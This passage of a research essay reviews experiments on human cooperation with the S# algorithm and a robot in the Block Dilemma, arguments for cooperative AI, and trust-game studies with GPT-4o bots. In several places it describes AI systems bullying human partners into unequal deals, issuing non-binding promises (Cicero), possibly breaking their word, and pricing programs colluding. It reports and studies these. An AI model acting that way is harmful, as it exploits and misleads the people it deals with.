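This also suggests why silent bots did well in the prisoner's dilemma and badly in the Block Dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious fair deal and also meets the bot's starting aspiration of 3. The Block Dilemma has two reasonable fair deals, and people and S# tend to prefer different ones.

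### A visible robot and a disguised algorithm

Whiting and colleagues had 45 people play the Block Dilemma with Tibor, a robot arm that picked up the blocks with a gripper and had a face on a screen. S# chose Tibor's moves. Participants could speak to the robot using a list of phrases, and S# took their proposals into account in every condition.

The researchers varied two kinds of signals from the robot. Strategy signals were spoken proposals and statements of what the robot expected from its partner. "Personal touch" signals included facial expressions, blinking, following people with its eyes and talking about its feelings. Some participants met a robot that used both kinds, some met one that used only one kind, and some met one that used neither.

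Without either, people and the robot cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, even counting the safe split. Only three of the 12 participants in this condition took turns at the squares for two rounds in a row. The cooperation rate was more than twice as high in each of the other conditions. Strategy signals significantly increased overall cooperation and turn-taking at the squares.

Personal touch alone also increased overall cooperation, surprisingly, since polite messages without plans had little effect in the study of message styles. This is possibly because the robot's expressions reflected the internal state of S#, so people may have inferred from an angry face that they had broken a deal. The game and the robot were also different, and 45 people across four conditions are too few to support strong conclusions about the contrast.

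Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed taking turns or agreed to it at some point, though only 12 made it their first proposal. When the robot gave signals of either kind, 23 of the 28 pairs that discussed the plan eventually carried it out. When it gave none, three of the eight pairs did. In two of the failed games, the person proposed taking turns and then refused to let the robot have the squares when its turn came. In another, the person tried to follow the plan but the robot tried to bully them.

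These results partly address the concern about disclosure. Participants could see that they were playing a robot, and its messages still helped a great deal. But the study did not compare the talking robot with an identical partner that people believed to be human, so disclosure may have reduced cooperation.

In the final experiment, a person working with the researchers sat across from each of ten participants and secretly chose the blocks that S# selected. Neither player could communicate. The results resembled those with the silent robot. These pairs fought, which loses both players money, significantly more than pairs of ordinary people did. They also cooperated less overall, though that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.087).

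Whiting and colleagues conclude that S#'s strategy was the main cause of the trouble, because people fought with it even when they thought they were playing a human. That seems right for this game, but a sample of ten is far too small to rule out a penalty for being known to be a machine, especially a penalty as small as the ten points in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Who gains from cooperation

Across all the conditions with the robot, it earned an average of $0.90 per round and its human partners only $0.61. The averages by type of pair show how messages affected this gap:

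| Pair in the Block Dilemma | Person's earnings per round | Partner's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, no communication | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Two people, free conversation | $1.08 | $1.08 |
| Person and robot, no strategy signals | $0.46 | $0.76 |
| Person and robot, with strategy signals | $0.76 | $1.04 |

Strategy signals raised the person's earnings by 30 cents and the robot's by 28 cents, so the gap between them stayed almost the same. People who played the robot with strategy signals earned a little more than people in silent human pairs, but 32 cents less than people in human pairs who could talk freely.

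The last comparison also bears on whether S#'s fixed list of messages held people back in the 2018 experiment. In the Block Dilemma, two people talking freely earned a combined $2.16 per round, compared with $1.80 for a person and a robot using strategy signals. The experiments were small and separate, and the robot's partners could use only listed phrases, so the results don't settle the question. They suggest that people who talk freely are harder for S# to match.

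The robot's larger share is consistent with its proposals. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy signals, it proposed that it should always get the squares, while people made the same demand for themselves in only four. The rule for choosing experts encourages this because it removes deals that would give S# too little, but never those that would give it too much. Lowering the starting aspiration would let S# consider the safe split sooner, but it would not filter out the bullying offers.

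S# is cooperative in the sense that it makes deals that leave both players better off than fighting, and in the earlier experiments it usually kept them. But it bargains for its owner, partly by design, because Crandall and colleagues wanted machines that could represent their owners among people with different interests. People earned more with EEE#, the lenient alternative, than with S#, but partly by exploiting EEE#. A person dealing with S# would do better to think of it as a tough but mostly reliable negotiator than as a partner looking for an even split.

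The 2018 paper's measure can miss this because it counts rounds of mutual cooperation and does not show who earned more in the other rounds. People's opinions of their partner may not show it either. In the study of message styles, participants earned less with S# than with EEE#, yet they rated the polite and neutral versions of the two algorithms about equally.

Whiting and colleagues suggest two ways to improve such machines. The first is to predict how people will behave and adapt to it, for example by accepting the safe split when nobody can talk. This would probably reduce fighting, but people are hard to model accurately, and the machine might give up on better deals too early. The second is to keep proposing the more profitable deal while making it look less risky to people. This could raise everyone's earnings, but the robot's strategy signals already did so without narrowing the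 gap in earnings, so a designer who also wants a fair division would have to build that in separately.

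## The result in arguments for cooperative AI, 2020 to 2026

While Whiting and colleagues studied why one robot came into conflict with its partners, other researchers asked whether the field of AI should put more work into cooperation. The 2018 study has a small place in that argument. Language models have since changed what talking machines can do and raised the question of whether people can rely on their statements.

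### The case for studying cooperation

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "cooperative AI" for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It notes that AI researchers have measured much of their progress by zero-sum games such as chess, Go and StarCraft II.

To check whether the field leaned towards conflict, they sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. Of the citations that machine learning papers made to work on several interacting agents, 10–15% were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. The difference is clear, but the method is rough, and even in machine learning most of the citations were to other work.

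Dafoe and colleagues then argue that pure conflict is rare. They point to the same 144 two-player games on which Crandall's team tested S++. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, since two of the three can gain by joining forces. Counting games this way treats every ordering of payoffs as equally common, which may not be true in real life, so I would put more weight on their everyday examples. In one, a driver who wants to cross several busy lanes needs another driver to leave a gap. The other driver may be willing, but only if the first will keep moving across rather than stay in the lane. Both want to get ahead, but they also share an interest in avoiding a crash.

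Cooperation needs skills that zero-sum games hardly exercise. Dafoe and colleagues group these skills under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and use simple games to show why one skill may not be enough. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone loses out. Saying "stag" can solve the problem, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best to follow through. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, talk may fail because one driver can announce that he will hold firm and the other can pretend not to hear. If a driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, he is committed to going straight, and the other does best to swerve. Institutions, such as a rule about who gives way, can spare both drivers the contest.

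Some methods carry over from zero-sum games. Dafoe and colleagues mention that researchers used a regret-minimising technique from poker to improve play in games with mixed interests. In a 2021 comment in *Nature*, however, Dafoe and five coauthors argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). If so, researchers have to work on it directly. The 2020 paper also supports starting early, because conventions are hard to change once many systems depend on them.

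### What S# adds

S# shows that simple rules and a short list of stock phrases can be enough for cooperation, at least in small games. It also supports the claim that cooperation needs distinct skills, because S++ outperformed 24 rivals when its partners were algorithms but seldom reached mutual cooperation with people. Dafoe and colleagues note a similar gap in driving, where self-driving cars that did well among themselves struggled with human drivers who edge forward at intersections.

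But S# leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard. It is given its partner's payoffs, so it doesn't have to work out what the partner wants. It also plays the same partner repeatedly, which gives both players a reason to keep their promises without contracts or courts. Preparing for a pandemic, another of Dafoe and colleagues' examples, offers neither advantage, so S# offers little guidance there. Governments would have to share the cost of vaccines and disease surveillance without knowing what each can afford, and trust each other not to hold back supplies in a crisis.

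The research agendas that cite the 2018 study make little use of it. Dafoe and colleagues cite it twice, once as an example of work on cooperation between people and machines and once for the remark that cheap talk can matter in negotiations. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) sets out a research programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing disastrous conflicts among advanced AI systems. It mentions S# once, as further reading on when people come to believe an AI system's commitments. The 2018 results provide only indirect evidence on that question, from how people played.

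Rahwan, Crandall and Bonnefon, who were closely involved in this work, proposed a different role for machines in *Intelligent machines as social catalysts* (2020). Such machines would help groups of people work together by defusing hostility, keeping a team on task and making sure that everyone contributes. S#'s success as a player with its own payoffs is not much evidence that a machine could fill this role. A catalyst has to notice changes of mood and attempts to save face, while S# reacts to events such as a broken deal.

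### Threats, cartels and the reply

Dafoe and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the skills that help people cooperate can also help them coerce each other. Someone who understands a partner well also knows the partner's weaknesses, and whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Cooperation can also hurt people outside the group. Criminals use reputation systems to find reliable accomplices, and firms' pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

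Clifton gives an example of a threat game. If the target gives in, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. In a single encounter, the target can refuse and expect the threatener to back down, since carrying out the threat would only leave the threatener worse off. If the two meet repeatedly, losing 2 once may be worthwhile for the threatener, because each later success brings in 5. Clifton warns that research on credible commitment could make threats more common and more effective.

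S# shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. Its trigger strategies use the same kind of punishment to enforce fair terms and bullying ones. Removing the punishment is not a good solution, because people often succeeded in exploiting the more lenient EEE#. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, cooperation often depends on punishment.

In reply, they hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make society better off overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and they think it plausible that this will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Gains in coercive skill should partly cancel out, just as two chess players stay about level if both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also argue that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones throughout history, from single cells to organisms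 and from tribes to states.

The argument about cancelling out works only if both sides improve. It does not cover a company that bargains through a skilled program with a customer who has none, and the unequal earnings in the Block Dilemma are a small example of what can happen. The historical argument seems weaker still, since large states have cooperated internally while conquering their neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the hypothesis holds, and it depends heavily on the condition "widely shared".

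They also suggest that researchers could favour skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Cheap talk may be one of these, because a listener who gains nothing from it can ignore it. The experiments with the Block Dilemma partly support this, since the robot's proposals raised its partners' earnings as well as its own. However, a partner who ignores a warning from S# is still punished. Listeners must also recognise bad advice before they can ignore it, which is harder when the speaker is fluent and persuasive.

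### From stock phrases to free conversation

S# chooses its message and its move from the same plan, so its words usually match what it does next. A language model can discuss any deal in ordinary language, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will do what it says.

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was an early attempt to combine strategic planning with natural language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Like S#, it could change its plan after sending a message, so its promises were not binding.

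More recent experiments have used general-purpose language models without a separate planner. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 participants in total, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. The team, which includes Rahwan and Bonnefon, also described two experiments with 675 people in a conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*.

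In each round of their game, a "selector" receives 10 points and can keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returns as many of them as it likes. Before deciding, the selector can send each candidate a question, and the candidates answer in their own words. Everyone then moves to a new group, so the same three players never meet twice.

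The bots ran on a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave each bot a name and a personality and explained the rules, but did not tell it how to play or let it learn between rounds.

The first experiment compared all-human groups with groups of ten people and five bots, without telling anyone that bots might be present. In the mixed groups, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points and human candidates 11.4. Selectors therefore nearly doubled their money when they invested in a bot but gained little when they invested in a person. They still chose bots and people about equally often, although the bots were in principle easy to spot because their messages averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people's.

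The selectors' guesses about what candidates would return help explain why. Selectors underestimated the bots' returns by an average of 5.4 points. Their guesses about people were accurate at first but 4.0 points too high by the last round. They had noticed that some candidates were generous, but not which ones, so they credited people with some of the bots' generosity.

### Does experience overcome the bias against bots?

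In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants that some candidates could be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon showing which candidates were bots. Each participant played ten rounds.

| Condition | Investments in people | Investments in bots |
|---|---|---|
| Identities hidden, all rounds | 50% | 50% |
| Identities shown, first two rounds | 59% | 41% |
| Identities shown, last five rounds | 42% | 58% |

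People who could see the labels at first avoided the bots but came to prefer them. They also made better choices overall, falling an average of 2.7 points short of the best payoff available to them, compared with 3.9 points when identities were hidden.

Selectors' early avoidance of bots in the 2025 game agrees with Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' 2019 finding that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a bot. The later reversal qualifies their other finding, that experience did not noticeably reduce this difference. Experience can overcome the bias against bots, at least when the bots' advantage is easy to see. Selectors could compare people and bots side by side, and after each round they learned what both candidates had been willing to return. The bots were also far more generous than people, whatever their partners did. In the 2019 study, each participant had a single silent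 partner, and a participant's distrust could make a bot less cooperative.

The evidence that selectors' choices changed is not very strong. Each condition had only 15 groups, and the early preference for people and the later preference for bots both only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.038 for each). The evidence that their beliefs changed is stronger. By the last round with labels, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

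These results also change the argument about disclosure. In 2019, telling people the truth about a bot seemed to have a drawback and no clear benefit to cooperation. In this game it had a drawback at the start and a benefit later, because people could learn that bots were generous only if they knew which candidates were bots. Someone who deals with a bot only once would experience only the drawback.

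Jiang and colleagues cite both the 2018 and the 2019 study for the claim that people trust algorithms less than other people. The 2019 study supports the claim directly, but the 2018 study is an odd choice because the interface in its final experiment hid which partners were machines, and participants rated S# and human partners about equally.

Their game is not a repeated game in the sense of the 2018 paper, because selectors learned about bots as a group, not about one partner, and the bots could not punish anyone or remember a broken deal. Selectors also could not exploit a generous bot, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma can by defecting. That matters because, as Bazazi notes, earlier research found that people are more likely to exploit AI agents for personal gain than to exploit other people.

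In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) studied a trust game in which people invested repeatedly. Adults trusted AI and human partners about equally at the start, but invested more with AI partners as the game went on. They were also more willing to keep investing after an AI partner let them down. The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices and found that bad outcomes changed people's behaviour less when the partner was an AI.

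Such patience could help a relationship survive the kind of misunderstanding that often derailed games with S# when players could not exchange messages, but it could also protect a machine that cheats. Participants in this study did not start with the distrust found in the other two studies, so the bias against bots evidently depends on the setting.

People's willingness to cooperate may also depend on the machine's job. In an experiment that PsyPost reported on in 2026, AI made decisions on behalf of people. Their partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew this, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was involved. A person may willingly invest in a generous bot but resent someone who sends a bot to negotiate.

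People also seem to expect different reasoning from a language model. Clifton had asked how people imagine intelligent computers think, and illustrated the question with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others average 50, the best guess is about 33. If everyone sees this, the best guess drops to about 22, and so on down to zero. People usually stop well before zero because they assume others will not reason so far. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, the security expert Schneier quotes the abstract of a laboratory experiment in which people played such a game for money. They chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. According to the study's title, people expect both rationality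 and cooperation from the models.

### Generosity, bargaining and promises

GPT-4o's generosity is some evidence against the claim that cooperative intelligence will not emerge as a by-product. OpenAI did not build the model for trust games, and the researchers gave it no strategy, yet it returned about two-thirds more than people did. Jiang and colleagues think this behaviour probably comes from developers' efforts to make models beneficial, or from the preferences of the people who rate models' answers during training.

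But generosity is only part of what Dafoe and colleagues had in mind. The bots in this game never had to find a deal, hold a partner to it or recover from a betrayal, as S# was built to do. The result suggests that general training can produce a generous partner, but it does not show that it can also produce a capable negotiator. Models stronger than GPT-4o may behave differently in either respect.

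Generosity also doesn't mean that a model keeps its word. In Jiang and colleagues' game, each bot wrote a message and then, with that message in its prompt, chose how much to return. No rule required the bot to do what it had said. S#, by contrast, chooses a plan first and then describes it. The paper reports how much the bots returned, but not whether they returned what they had promised. A bot that promised 20 points and returned 15 would have broken its word, but could still look generous compared with the average person.

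Measuring this would be fairly simple. Researchers would have a language model and a person play a repeated game, record every promise specific enough to check, and compare each one with the next move. The important cases are those where a player would gain by breaking the promise, since otherwise there is no incentive to break it. Crandall's team made a similar comparison for people in 2018.

Clifton suggests that the credibility of an agent's commitments probably depends on how well others can interpret its workings. A programmer can see which expert S# is following and what that expert will do if the partner defects. A language model has no list of plans to inspect, so its partner has to judge its promises mainly by its past behavior.
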